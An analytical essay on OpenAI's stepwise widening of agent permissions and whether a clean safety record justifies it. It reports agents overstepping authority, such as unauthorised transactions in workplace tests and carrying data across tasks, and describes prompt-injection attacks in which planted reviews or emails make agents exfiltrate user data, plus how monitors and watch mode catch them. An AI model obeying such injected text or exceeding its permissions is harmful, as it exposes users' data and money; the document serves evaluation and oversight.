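# Absence of observed harm as a justification for widening AI agent permissions

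## Agent permissions and the case for widening them in steps

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions. For example, a chatbot might answer a question about shoes, while an agent can open the shop's website and order a pair. *Practices for governing agentic AI systems*, a white paper published in December 2023 by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes such systems as able to pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision. OpenAI released an agent called Operator in January 2025, which could browse websites and fill in forms. The company has since let its agents do more in steps, including running code, reading connected accounts, acting inside the user's own browser and making payments.

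Each step widened the agents' permissions, meaning what the product lets an agent do or reach, with or without asking the user first. A company that wants to widen a permission needs a reason to think the result will be safe enough. One readily available reason is that the agent has worked under the narrower permission for months and nobody has reported serious damage. How strongly this supports widening the permission depends partly on how agents cause harm.

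### Buying a pair of shoes

Operator works on a web page much as a person does. Its model takes in screenshots, moves a cursor and types. The *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document OpenAI published with the product, explains the rules OpenAI set for Operator using the example of a user who wants new shoes. The task is to buy the shoes, and the actions that make it up are searching for shoes, going to the retailer's checkout page and completing the order.

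Permissions apply at both levels. Opening the shop's site and charging the card require separate permissions, and searching the user's inbox for a discount code requires a third. An agent with permission to pay can buy a bad pair instead of only recommending it.

OpenAI graded Operator's tasks and actions by how much they could harm the user or others, and by how easily someone could undo the harm. Buying the wrong pair of shoes ranked low, as a frustrating inconvenience, though OpenAI still required a safeguard before the purchase. Trading stocks ranked so high that OpenAI barred Operator from doing it.

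The system card traces harm to three parties, any of which may be "misaligned", meaning roughly that it is working against what it should be doing. The user may ask for something harmful, such as ordering shoes on a stolen card. The model may make a mistake on an honest request, such as ordering the wrong size or sending the shoes to an old address. OpenAI said such mistakes could range from a typo in an email to a large payment to the wrong party. The website may contain harmful instructions, such as a customer review that tells agents to copy the buyer's name and address into a form on another site.

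That last case is a prompt injection, which consists of instructions hidden in content an agent reads and meant to make it act against its user's wishes. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares the technique to phishing and gives a more serious example. A user asks an agent to deal with the night's email, and a message from an attacker causes the agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. Sending private data to someone who should not have it is called data exfiltration.

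OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies ordinary security analysis to agents. An attacker needs a "source", which is some way to influence the agent, and a "sink", which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the shoe shop, the source is the planted review and the sink is the agent's ability to submit a form or pay. A new permission often adds a sink, and it may also add sources, since an agent that can read email reads whatever strangers send.

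OpenAI's safeguards apply at different points along this path. In a confirmation, the agent pauses to ask the user to approve an action, such as paying for the shoes. Watch mode, used on sensitive sites such as email, pauses the agent whenever the user goes idle or leaves the page. A separate model, the prompt injection monitor, checks what the agent sees and pauses the agent if an attack seems to be under way. The agent also refuses some tasks outright, which in Operator's first version included banking transactions.

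By 2026 OpenAI had put more emphasis on limiting the damage from attacks that succeed. It compared an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker and get away with it, so a sensible employer caps the refunds, which leaves the worker with a narrow permission.

Developers look for weaknesses by red-teaming, which means attacking their own system or hiring others to attack it. Before releasing Operator, OpenAI had its own staff attack a version with no safeguards. It then added an initial set of safeguards and asked outside testers in twenty countries to get around them. Because the agent had access to the real internet, OpenAI advised these testers to avoid tasks that could do real harm, and some of them built mock websites and mailboxes to attack instead. OpenAI conceded that the findings might therefore miss the worst that could happen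 in real use.

Such tests usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If testers plant a hundred hostile reviews and the agent obeys twenty, the rate is 20 percent. The rate applies only to the attacks and set-up tested. In 2025, for example, outside researchers reported a hostile email that worked half the time when the user gave ChatGPT one particular, rather broad instruction about the day's mail.

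A demonstrated attack is one that researchers have shown to work, without known harm to a real user. Observed harm is damage to a real person or organisation that somebody noticed and traced to an agent. A product can be open to many demonstrated attacks without any observed harm.

### Why OpenAI releases in steps

OpenAI calls its general policy iterative deployment. It releases systems in steps and uses what it learns from each release to make the next one safer. The company traces the idea to GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld for fear of misuse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now considers that fear misplaced, but it led the company to iterative deployment. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) counts the strategy among the most important things OpenAI has figured out.

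The first reason for the policy is that real use reveals what tests miss. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020 and later reported, in *Language model safety and misuse*, that it had learned things about abuse that it could not have learned otherwise. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) makes the point more generally, saying "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. It proposes releasing new systems gradually, with safeguards, to a steadily broadening group.

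According to the Operator system card, OpenAI expected its agent to run into situations that no test had covered and attackers to invent new prompt injections. It therefore began with a small group of users and planned to widen access as it learned.

The most detailed case for this first reason came in July 2026 and concerned a model that only OpenAI's staff were using and that could work on a problem alone for very long stretches. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, where earlier controls had checked actions one at a time. Then it restored limited access. The company concluded, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every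 behavior," and it wants the lessons of limited use built into safeguards before access expands.

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 statement by OpenAI, gives a second reason for a gradual transition, which is that people, policymakers and institutions would have time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and write regulation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) OpenAI hoped that deploying weaker versions first would avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right". The statement also says that people should be able to work out collectively what they want "while the stakes are relatively low", a phrase central to much of the later debate.

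OpenAI's later *Ten years* also says that early releases let people form intuitions about the technology, and it calls iterative deployment one of the company's best decisions. OpenAI applied the same idea to agents when it compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s, which ordinary users had to learn about before they could handle them.

Both reasons rely on a belief about how AI progresses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views. If AGI arrives as a sudden jump, today's systems offer only practice and should be treated with more caution than their power seems to warrant. If AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI used to hold the first view and now holds the second, on which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

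OpenAI has attached conditions to iterative deployment. It described insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and foresaw cases in which it would release a system only to trusted users or into constrained environments. In 2023 it had already said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. Altman wrote in April 2026 that iterative deployment is not meant to be the company's only safety strategy.

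The newest statement is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they want those limits to loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that they want developers to show that enough safeguards are in place before passing each threshold. The proposal is about the capability of future systems, not what a shopping agent may do, but like the policy on permissions, it would relax a constraint as evidence comes in. The required evidence is about safeguards, and Constantin noted that the post does not name anyone who would check.

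### The argument in five steps

Iterative deployment is a policy for learning, and a developer can learn a great deal from failures, as the July 2026 episode shows. But the policy does not settle when a permission should widen. The nearest thing to a rule in OpenAI's texts is Altman's promise of caution under uncertainty and of "relaxing constraints with more evidence", which does not specify what evidence would be enough. The following is a rough reconstruction, not in OpenAI's own words, of the reasoning when part of the evidence is that nothing much has gone wrong.

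1. People have tested and used the agent with narrow permissions.
2. They observed little or no harm.
3. If harm had occurred, somebody would have observed it.
4. The wider permission is similar enough to the narrow one for the record to carry over.
5. So the wider permission is acceptable.

The shoe example shows how this would work in practice. In November 2026, OpenAI launched a payment feature, starting with Pro subscribers in the United States. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that agents can now pay without access to the user's card details, with a security check for every purchase. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the payment with, for example, a fingerprint.

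The next widening may cover purchases. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set spending limits, categories or time periods. This would suit dots, the company's always-on agents. Users give dots goals and, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), define what they may do on their own. A user might then allow a dot to buy one pair of running shoes for under $120 some time this month, and learn of the purchase when the parcel arrives.

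If OpenAI defended that change by citing a year of individually approved purchases with no observed harm, each step of the argument would need its own kind of support.

The record of testing and use bears on premise 1. It includes system cards, accounts of red-teaming, and figures on how often agents took the action in question. The relevant measure is exposure, the number of occasions on which a given harm could have happened. For a wrong purchase, exposure is the number of purchases agents have made, which is much smaller than the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, 1.2 billion by OpenAI's count.

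Premise 2 rests on incident reports and on statements by the company, such as two from OpenAI. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet seen significant adoption" of prompt injection by attackers, but that it expected them to put serious effort into it. In July 2026 it reported no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access to its long-running model. A demonstrated attack does not contradict such statements, but it raises the question of whether the harm has not shown up because nobody has tried the attack on real users or because nobody noticed when it worked.

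Premise 3 covers that, and it needs evidence about what the monitors catch, what the company logs, whether users complain or dispute a charge, and whether anyone can trace the damage back to an agent. Even within a single purchase, some harms can be easier to detect than others. A buyer who opens the box will see if the agent ordered the wrong shoes, but not if it also gave the buyer's address to a stranger.

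Premise 4 requires comparing the two permissions, and preferably testing the new one directly. OpenAI did some of this in March 2025, when it offered Operator's model to developers through its API, an interface that lets other companies build the model into their own software. OpenAI listed the added risks: the model had less exposure to tasks outside a browser and might make more mistakes there, a successful prompt injection could do more damage on a user's own computer, and abusers could automate spam or fraud on a larger scale. It then red-teamed these risks separately. Attack success rates also bear on this premise, provided the testers attacked the agent with its new permissions and not only its old ones.

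The conclusion requires a judgement that no safety record contains, because "acceptable" does not mean harmless. *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (Tangermann, 2026), a hostile piece, quotes a *Politico* interview in which the OpenAI chief said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Altman would not give up those benefits for a guarantee of no major hacks and no scams, because he thinks people will do far more good than harm with the technology. Anyone who accepts that weighing in general still has to do it for each permission, with evidence on how useful the permission is, how bad its failures could be and who would bear the harm. Failures could be worse with bank transfers than with shoe purchases, for example, because the buyer can return the shoes but money sent to the wrong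 account may be gone for good.

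## What OpenAI published with each new permission

OpenAI usually publishes something about safety when it gives an agent a new permission, but the kind of evidence varies a lot. Some releases came with a system card full of test scores. For others, OpenAI described its red-teaming without giving results, or explained how the product's design limits damage. Its announcements of payment features also cited ChatGPT's number of weekly users, which does not measure exposure.

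| Release | What the agent could newly do | Who got it first | Evidence published at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Browse websites, fill in forms and place orders in a remote browser | A small group of users | System card with measured results; red-teaming described |
| Computer use in the API, March 2025 | Work inside other companies' software, including outside a browser | Selected developers | Addition to the Operator card; red-teaming described without figures |
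| o3 version of Operator, May 2025 | Nothing new: a different model with the same permissions | Operator's existing users | System card addendum with measured results |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Run code in a terminal and read connected accounts | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers | System card with measured results; red-teaming described without results |
| Instant Checkout, September 2025 | Pass an order and a payment to a merchant from inside the chat | US users, including those on the free plan | Design assurances; ChatGPT usage figure |
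| Atlas browser, October 2025 | Act in the user's own browser, on sites where the user has signed in | Mac users, with the agent for paying subscribers | Red-teaming described without results; design limits |
| ChatGPT Work, July 2026 | Carry out long jobs across apps and files | Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans; every plan in the desktop app | System card for the underlying models; prompt injection results added in August |
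| Dots, September 2026 | Keep working unprompted, with a cloud computer and browser of their own | Pro and some business plans | System card appendix with measured results; red-teaming described |
| ChatGPT Wallet, November 2026 | Pay by card in online shops, with the user's approval | US Pro subscribers aged 18 and over | Design assurances; ChatGPT usage figure |

The two payment features stand out because they came with design assurances but no test scores. A design assurance can be good evidence. For example, an agent that never receives a card number cannot leak it, which is clear without red-team testing. But a design assurance covers only the harm the designers had in mind, and withholding the card number does not protect a buyer whose agent has picked a dishonest shop.

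### From Operator to ChatGPT agent

Operator's system card included measurements of mistakes, confirmations and prompt injection. OpenAI linked the small first release to the restrictions it had placed on its outside testers, and planned to widen access as it learned. It did not say what it would have to learn first, or what finding would stop the rollout.

Seven weeks later OpenAI let selected developers build Operator's model into their own software. Testers checked whether they could talk the model out of its refusals, whether it made harmful mistakes outside the browser and whether it skipped confirmations. OpenAI reported that the existing safeguards helped but left room for mistakes and for misuse by developers, and it gave no rates. The model scored 38.1 percent on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on an ordinary computer, and OpenAI concluded that it was not yet highly reliable there.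 OpenAI recommended human oversight and supplied an isolated environment to run the model in. It therefore widened this permission without waiting for a good record in the new setting, and relied partly on the developers to prevent harm. That may be a reasonable way to learn from a few well-informed customers.

In May 2025 OpenAI replaced the model inside Operator with one based on o3, one of its reasoning models. In an addendum to the o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) said it had kept the same layers of safeguards and had trained the new model on extra examples of when to confirm and when to refuse. The model could write code but had no terminal, the text window where programmers type commands to a computer. The API kept the older model. The replacement changed no permissions, but it matters to any argument from Operator's record because the earlier months of use involved a different model.

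OpenAI gave its agent a terminal in July 2025. *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent that combined Operator's browsing with long research tasks, code and "connectors", which let it read accounts such as Google Drive. Particle News reported that Pro, Plus and Team subscribers got the agent immediately and that Enterprise and Education customers would get it within weeks. OpenAI warned that a prompt injection could do more damage than in earlier products because the agent had more tools at once. It also published scores for the new agent, some of which were lower than the o3 Operator's.

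Several cybersecurity organisations also attacked ChatGPT agent before its release. OpenAI withheld the details of their attacks to avoid helping future attackers, which is a fair reason. But it also left out the overall success rate, which would have revealed much less. Without that rate, readers cannot tell how often these testers broke the agent.

Outsiders had little to add at this stage. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of what developers disclose about their agents, lists the training against prompt injection and the refusal of harmful tasks in its *ChatGPT Agent* entry, but it takes both from OpenAI's own card. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* questioned OpenAI's assurance that "you're always in control". It asked what permissions the connectors need and what happens to data belonging to the user's family or employer. A confirmation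 protects the user who answers it, but not a colleague whose email the agent has just read, because the colleague never sees the request.

### Instant Checkout and Atlas

In September 2025, OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) introduced Instant Checkout. A user could ask for something like the best running shoes under $100, and ChatGPT would show products. If the merchant took part, the user could tap "Buy" and confirm the order, address and payment. ChatGPT then sent the details to the merchant in a fixed format, rather than navigating the shop's web pages as Operator did. The merchant accepted or declined the order and, if it accepted, charged the card and shipped the goods.

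This permission was narrow. Users could buy one item at a time, at first only from US sellers on Etsy. OpenAI promised that users would confirm each step, that the merchant would receive only the information needed for the order, and that each payment token (a stand-in for the card) would work only for a specific amount and merchant. Instructions planted in a review could not easily have redirected such a payment to someone else. The announcement contained no measured safety results, which is less worrying for a feature this constrained than it would have been for Operator.

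Instant Checkout was available from the first day to Free, Plus and Pro users across the United States, while Operator had gone to a small group. OpenAI opened the Instant Checkout announcement by citing ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. That figure was the feature's possible audience, since nobody had yet bought anything through it.

OpenAI quickly moved away from Instant Checkout and by March 2026 had a redesigned experience for finding and comparing products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) says the feature struggled, and Fortune (2026) notes that it worked only with select merchants. These are commercial problems, and none of the three outlets links the retreat to fraud, mistaken purchases or an attack, so it should not count as a safety lesson. If few people used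 the button, OpenAI was also left with little payment history to draw on.

Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, followed in October 2025, first for Mac. Its agent mode let ChatGPT act in the user's tabs, including on sites where the user was signed in. At launch, OpenAI cited thousands of hours of red-teaming and warned that its safeguards would not stop every attack. It barred the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files or installing extensions, and kept a form of watch mode for sensitive sites such as banks.

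Atlas does not appear to have had its own system card at launch. OpenAI had published scores for its agent, ChatGPT agent, in July, but those came from a remote browser where the user had to sign the agent in to each site. In the user's own browser, a hijacked agent may have access to many accounts that are already signed in. Premise 4 needs support for this setting, and OpenAI published a description of its testing at launch and an account of automated attacks on Atlas two months later.

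OpenAI later gave users a way to narrow their agents' permissions. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting that limits or turns off features connecting ChatGPT to the web and to other services. Enterprise customers got it in February 2026 and personal accounts in June. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* reports that Simon Willison, a software developer who has long written about prompt injection, liked the setting because it relies on fixed controls that a manipulated model cannot override. He added that its existence implies that ChatGPT without it cannot fully block a determined attempt to steal data. Lockdown Mode also switches off shopping agents, so users who want the strongest protection cannot let an agent shop for them.

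### ChatGPT Work

ChatGPT Work, an OpenAI agent, takes on long jobs such as analysing a month's budget or preparing a sales meeting. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* describes a phased release. The desktop app had the agent on every plan from the start. On the web and on phones, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans got it first, and Plus and Business plans got it a few days later. OpenAI told users that they could follow the agent's progress and "approve important actions".

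ChatGPT Work arrived as OpenAI was releasing its GPT-5.6 models after a more cautious start. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), access began in late June with a small group of trusted partners, at the request of the US government. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added prompt-injection results to the card on 3 August, when ChatGPT Work was already in use, and that attacks succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through direct chat. This difference is relevant to ChatGPT Work because an agent that works across a person's apps and files handles a lot of outside content.

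OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with the next model, gives more figures on the same models. OpenAI designed workplace tests for ChatGPT Work with vague instructions, lookalike files and tangled access rights, so that an agent could easily do something its user had not wanted, though every task could be completed safely. Without a confirmation policy, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the family, had a rate of 38 percent for unauthorised transactions. The rate fell to 7.4 percent when OpenAI added the policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask that users of the product get by default. GPT-6 Astra scored 6.8 percent without the policy and 4.3 percent with it.

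OpenAI built these tests to be hard, so 7.4 percent is not an estimate of the share of real purchases that go wrong. The comparison within the test is more informative because it shows that, for the older model, most of the protection against unwanted spending came from the rule to ask first. A clean record under that rule would be poor evidence of how the same model would behave without it.

### Dots

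OpenAI launched dots, powered by GPT-6 Astra, on 29 September 2026. Keverenge (2026) explains in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and asks for approval before sensitive actions. In *Introducing dots*, OpenAI repeated the promise that "You're always in control", which Privacy International had questioned for ChatGPT agent.

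On launch day, OpenAI added an appendix on Dots to the Astra system card instead of publishing a separate card. This appendix is the fullest published evidence for any of the later steps. It addresses the risks of an agent that runs continuously, beginning with the constant flow of messages it reads from strangers.

In one test, each dot received 500 simulated emails, including 166 that an automated attacker wrote to make it disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. Over 100 runs, the dots received 16,600 of these hostile emails, and OpenAI counted none as successful. In a second test, the attacker kept rewriting a single email based on the dot's responses. It made 2,638 valid attempts, and all of them failed.

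Human testers found weaknesses even though an automated attacker had never succeeded in two long series of tests. The testers posed as coworkers, marketplace sites and other agents, using made-up data in realistic workspaces. Most hidden instructions and hostile attachments failed, as did every attempt to send data from a company address to an outside one. But the first round exposed problems in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and sought confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and retested selected scenarios, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

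When OpenAI launched dots, it acknowledged that it was still working on known vulnerabilities. It judged deployment "appropriate given the conditions required to exploit them". The attacks typically took a lot of preparation, needed either a very permissive user or advanced techniques across several apps, and were often hard to reproduce. This is the clearest reason OpenAI gave for any of the nine releases, and it depends on the known attacks being hard to carry out. Its weakness is that attackers can take their time preparing and share what works, and that a product like this attracts permissive users.

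Dots also face a risk unrelated to attackers, because a permission given for one job may not hold for the next. In 49 test episodes, OpenAI changed the rules halfway through a task, for example by withdrawing an authorisation. The dots adapted correctly in 45, including all 17 in which the permission changed explicitly, and OpenAI considered the other four somewhat ambiguous. In a second test, OpenAI put five or ten other tasks between a first and a last one, and the dot often had to work out from records and context what it was still allowed to do. OpenAI saw no severe violations, but moderate ones, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one or editing a shared document, occurred in 8.6 percent of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7 percent with ten.

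The last result deserves more attention than the zeros because a dot may work for the same person for months, and the test stopped at twelve tasks. Still, two data points are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI thinks a reasonable user might not strongly object to violations of this kind.

OpenAI's staff had used dots before the launch. The company replayed 5,000 of their requests to test a second model, which reviews risky commands and can block them. It did not publish how many things had gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong, in that early use, which would have been the most direct evidence for premise 2. An internal report with details unsuitable for the public informed the decision to launch, so OpenAI's leaders may have seen more evidence than the company published.

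On 2 December OpenAI opened dots to Plus, its $20-a-month tier (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). Dots could now also sign in to websites through a password manager. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, had asked Altman why only Pro subscribers got dots at first. Altman replied that dots use a lot of computing power, and that a limited rollout would help OpenAI and users learn how people use them. OpenAI said it expanded access in December because its models had become cheaper to run. Ortiz reports no safety finding from the first two months, good or bad. Dots arrived late in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland because regulatory approvals took time, so regulators influenced the timing there.

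### Three limits from 2025

OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent with three restrictions that it said it might revisit. It kept watch mode from Operator. It limited the terminal to fetching images, certain datasets and related information from the internet, which left a hijacked agent few ways to send a user's files elsewhere. It also switched off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, so that injected instructions could not make the agent reveal what it remembered.

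OpenAI tied a review of watch mode to progress on its other safeguards and to "what we learn from deployment". It wrote only that it might revisit the restrictions on the terminal and the memory. It gave no date and named no test the agent would have to pass.

Dots fit badly with restrictions of this kind because they keep working when nobody is watching and carry what they know from one app to another. The appendix on dots covers some of the same dangers, since its chained tasks test whether information leaks between jobs and its red-teamers tried to extract data. But OpenAI presented those results as a case for dots and did not refer back to the limits of 2025. It did not run the same attacks with memory on and off, which would have shown how much protection that limit gave, and it did not report what it had learned about watch mode from a year of use. The appendix also leaves unclear when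 OpenAI changed the limits on ChatGPT agent itself, and on what evidence.

### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI returned to payments in November 2026. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the user approves a purchase, such as with a fingerprint, the card network issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card. Each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed, and buyers keep their card's protection in eligible disputes, such as those over a defective item.

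These are strong protections against stolen card numbers and agents that pay without asking. They help less when the user approves a bad purchase, because a fingerprint proves only the agreement of a cardholder who may not have read the screen.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a system card or payment tests specifically for Wallet. The nearest substitute is the appendix on dots, which OpenAI published more than six weeks before Wallet's release. It covers tests with emails that tried to divert payments and work by human testers in shopping workflows. The only large number in the Wallet announcement was again the size of ChatGPT's audience.

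OpenAI said it was starting with Pro users in order to learn. It probably wanted to find out, among other things, whether payments would go through at all, since websites may block agents by accident and fraud systems may reject honest purchases. Other businesses block agents on purpose. Steele mentions Amazon's move against a shopping agent made by Meta, and new restrictions at United Airlines. After nineteen days, OpenAI extended Wallet to Plus subscribers in the United States. Ortiz gives no results from that period, which was too short for most buyers to receive a card statement and dispute a charge.

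OpenAI has said openly that it expects users will come to delegate purchases within preset limits. In the statement that Steele quotes, it promises enhanced safeguards for these purchases, including biometric checks and clear records of authorisation. A biometric check would establish that the user had set the limits but, unlike today's approval screen, would not give the user a chance to catch a particular mistake.

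### Does OpenAI argue from a clean record?

OpenAI does not appear to have cited a lack of incidents as its reason for widening any of these permissions. Its stated reasons include test results, the difficulty of known attacks, the wish to learn and cheaper computing. It came closest in July 2026, when it reported no serious circumvention by its long-running internal model, but it had added safeguards before restoring access.

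In places OpenAI has argued the opposite. Six days after publishing the Astra card, it added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". One of the tests behind this warning tempted Astra to break into parts of the test system it was not supposed to access. Astra never tried, but OpenAI said this was only limited evidence about other tasks. The warning was about tests, where OpenAI could inspect what the model had done, but it applies even more to everyday use, where a failure can go unnoticed.

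When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it turned on its safeguards against that danger as a precaution.

So the premise that an absence of observed harm justifies wider permissions is at most implicit in OpenAI's practice. Its phrases about rolling out "as we learn" can be read that way, but they could also describe a stricter practice, in which OpenAI looks for failures and widens access once it has fixed them. OpenAI seldom publishes what it learned between one step and the next, so outsiders can hardly tell whether it widened a permission because it had found and fixed problems or because nobody had complained.

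Jack Forestell, an executive at the card network Visa, an OpenAI partner, has put the argument most plainly. He expects people to approve most agent purchases themselves at first. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reports that he imagines the agent asking, after a thousand approvals, "Do you want me to just not check?"

In Forestell's picture, each user decides based on their own history, which is fairer than a company deciding for everyone. But somebody checked each of a thousand approved purchases, so the user needs to know how often they stopped or corrected the agent. If they never had to, the history is some evidence for removing the check, provided they were still reading the screen by the end. If they stepped in thirty times, the same harm-free history is a reason to keep the check.

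## Test scores for Operator and ChatGPT agent

In a test, unlike in everyday use, the developer knows how many chances the agent had to fail and can check what happened each time. OpenAI published test scores for three agents in 2025: the original Operator in January, the o3 version of Operator in May and ChatGPT agent in July. The scores cover prompt injection, ordinary mistakes, confirmations and refusals. How well they predict the agents' behavior in everyday use depends on how many cases OpenAI tested and, even more, on how it chose them.

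### Thirty-one prompt injections

OpenAI tested Operator's resistance to prompt injection on 31 scenarios, each of which had worked against an earlier version of the model. Automatic checks recorded whether each attack succeeded. The model was susceptible in 62 percent of cases without safeguards, 47 percent with extra written instructions as the only safeguard, and 23 percent in its final version.

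Obeying an injected instruction is not always harmful, so OpenAI also reviewed the examples by hand. It found only one that was truly concerning, which means the 23 percent is not a rate of serious failures. The prompt injection monitor caught that example, and watch mode also covered it.

It is also a rough figure, since 23 percent of 31 is about seven scenarios. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulated tests to show that the usual error bars are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred cases. One alternative they recommend is the Wilson score interval. If the agent fails k of n cases, p is k/n, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the interval is

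(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For seven failures in 31, this gives (0.288 ± 0.160) / 1.124, or about 11 to 40 percent. If the scenarios were a random sample from a larger collection of attacks, the agent's true failure rate on that collection could plausibly be anywhere in this range.

In May OpenAI reran the test on the o3 version and reported that susceptibility had fallen from 23 to 20 percent, a difference of about one scenario out of 31. The confidence interval for six failures runs from 9 to 36 percent, almost the same as before, so the result is no real evidence that the new model was safer. The earlier drop from 62 to 23 percent amounts to about twelve scenarios, and the interval for the unprotected model, 44 to 76 percent, lies wholly above the one for the final model. OpenAI's work on the model therefore clearly helped against these 31 attacks.

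Some of the percentages do not match any whole number of scenarios. For example, 19 of 31 would be 61 percent, not 62. OpenAI probably ran each scenario several times and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of chance in each scenario but adds no new attacks.

Even the Wilson interval may be too narrow, because it treats the scenarios as independent. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, point out that tasks within one application share menus and navigation, so an agent that fails one is more likely to fail the others. They studied task completion, but the same holds for attacks. If ten of the 31 scenarios were variations on a hostile email, they would provide less information than ten unrelated attacks.

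### Old failures and new attacks

A more basic problem is that OpenAI chose the scenarios because older models had failed them. The test is harder than a typical hostile web page because it leaves out attacks that never worked, but it is easier than a newly invented attack because OpenAI's developers already knew about the ones it includes. The 23 percent could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often Operator would obey a real attacker.

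Choosing past failures as tests can also make a model look improved when it is not. Suppose an agent falls for a certain email half the time. Testers try the email, see it work and add it to the set. When they run it again, the same agent has an even chance of passing. This may partly explain why Operator without safeguards fell for only 62 percent of the scenarios, although it was also a newer model than the ones that had failed. The comparison between 62 and 23 percent avoids this problem because OpenAI measured both after choosing the scenarios.

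A developer who adjusts a defence until it passes certain cases learns only that the defence works on those cases. OpenAI trained the o3 version of Operator to resist prompt injection with the same datasets and techniques it had used for the previous version, and then gave it the same test. OpenAI did not say whether the training data included the test's 31 scenarios or similar ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that this later model resisted 99.8 percent of attacks through connectors. OpenAI was more explicit about this score, explaining that it had taken its injection test cases from the same data it used for training, so the scores "don't represent a model's ability to generalize to new attacks". The next month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported 96.3 percent for the newer model, again on known attacks.

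D'Oro and colleagues give an extreme example of how a fixed test can mislead. They recorded a leading model's clicks and keystrokes whenever it completed a task, then wrote a small script that repeated them without looking at the screen. On OSWorld, the benchmark on which OpenAI had found Operator's model unreliable, the script scored 71.1 percent and the model it copied scored 70.6. When they used a test that varied the apps' data, appearance and starting screens, the script scored 6.9 percent and the model 45.7. Nobody has suggested that Operator passed its safety tests this way, but the example shows that a system can score well on a fixed set of tasks and fail almost completely on slightly different ones.

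The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared old and new prompt injection attacks in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published six days before Operator came out. The tests used an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model resisted previously known attacks much better than the version before it, and the strongest of them worked 11 percent of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then designed new attacks for this model using some of the tasks in a simulated workplace, and tested them on other tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack worked 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in simulated travel, banking and chat settings that they weren't designed for.

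Attackers also succeed more often when they can retry. CAISI tested attacks with five malicious goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57 percent for one attempt to 80 percent for 25. OpenAI did not say how its 23 percent figure would change if an attacker could keep trying.

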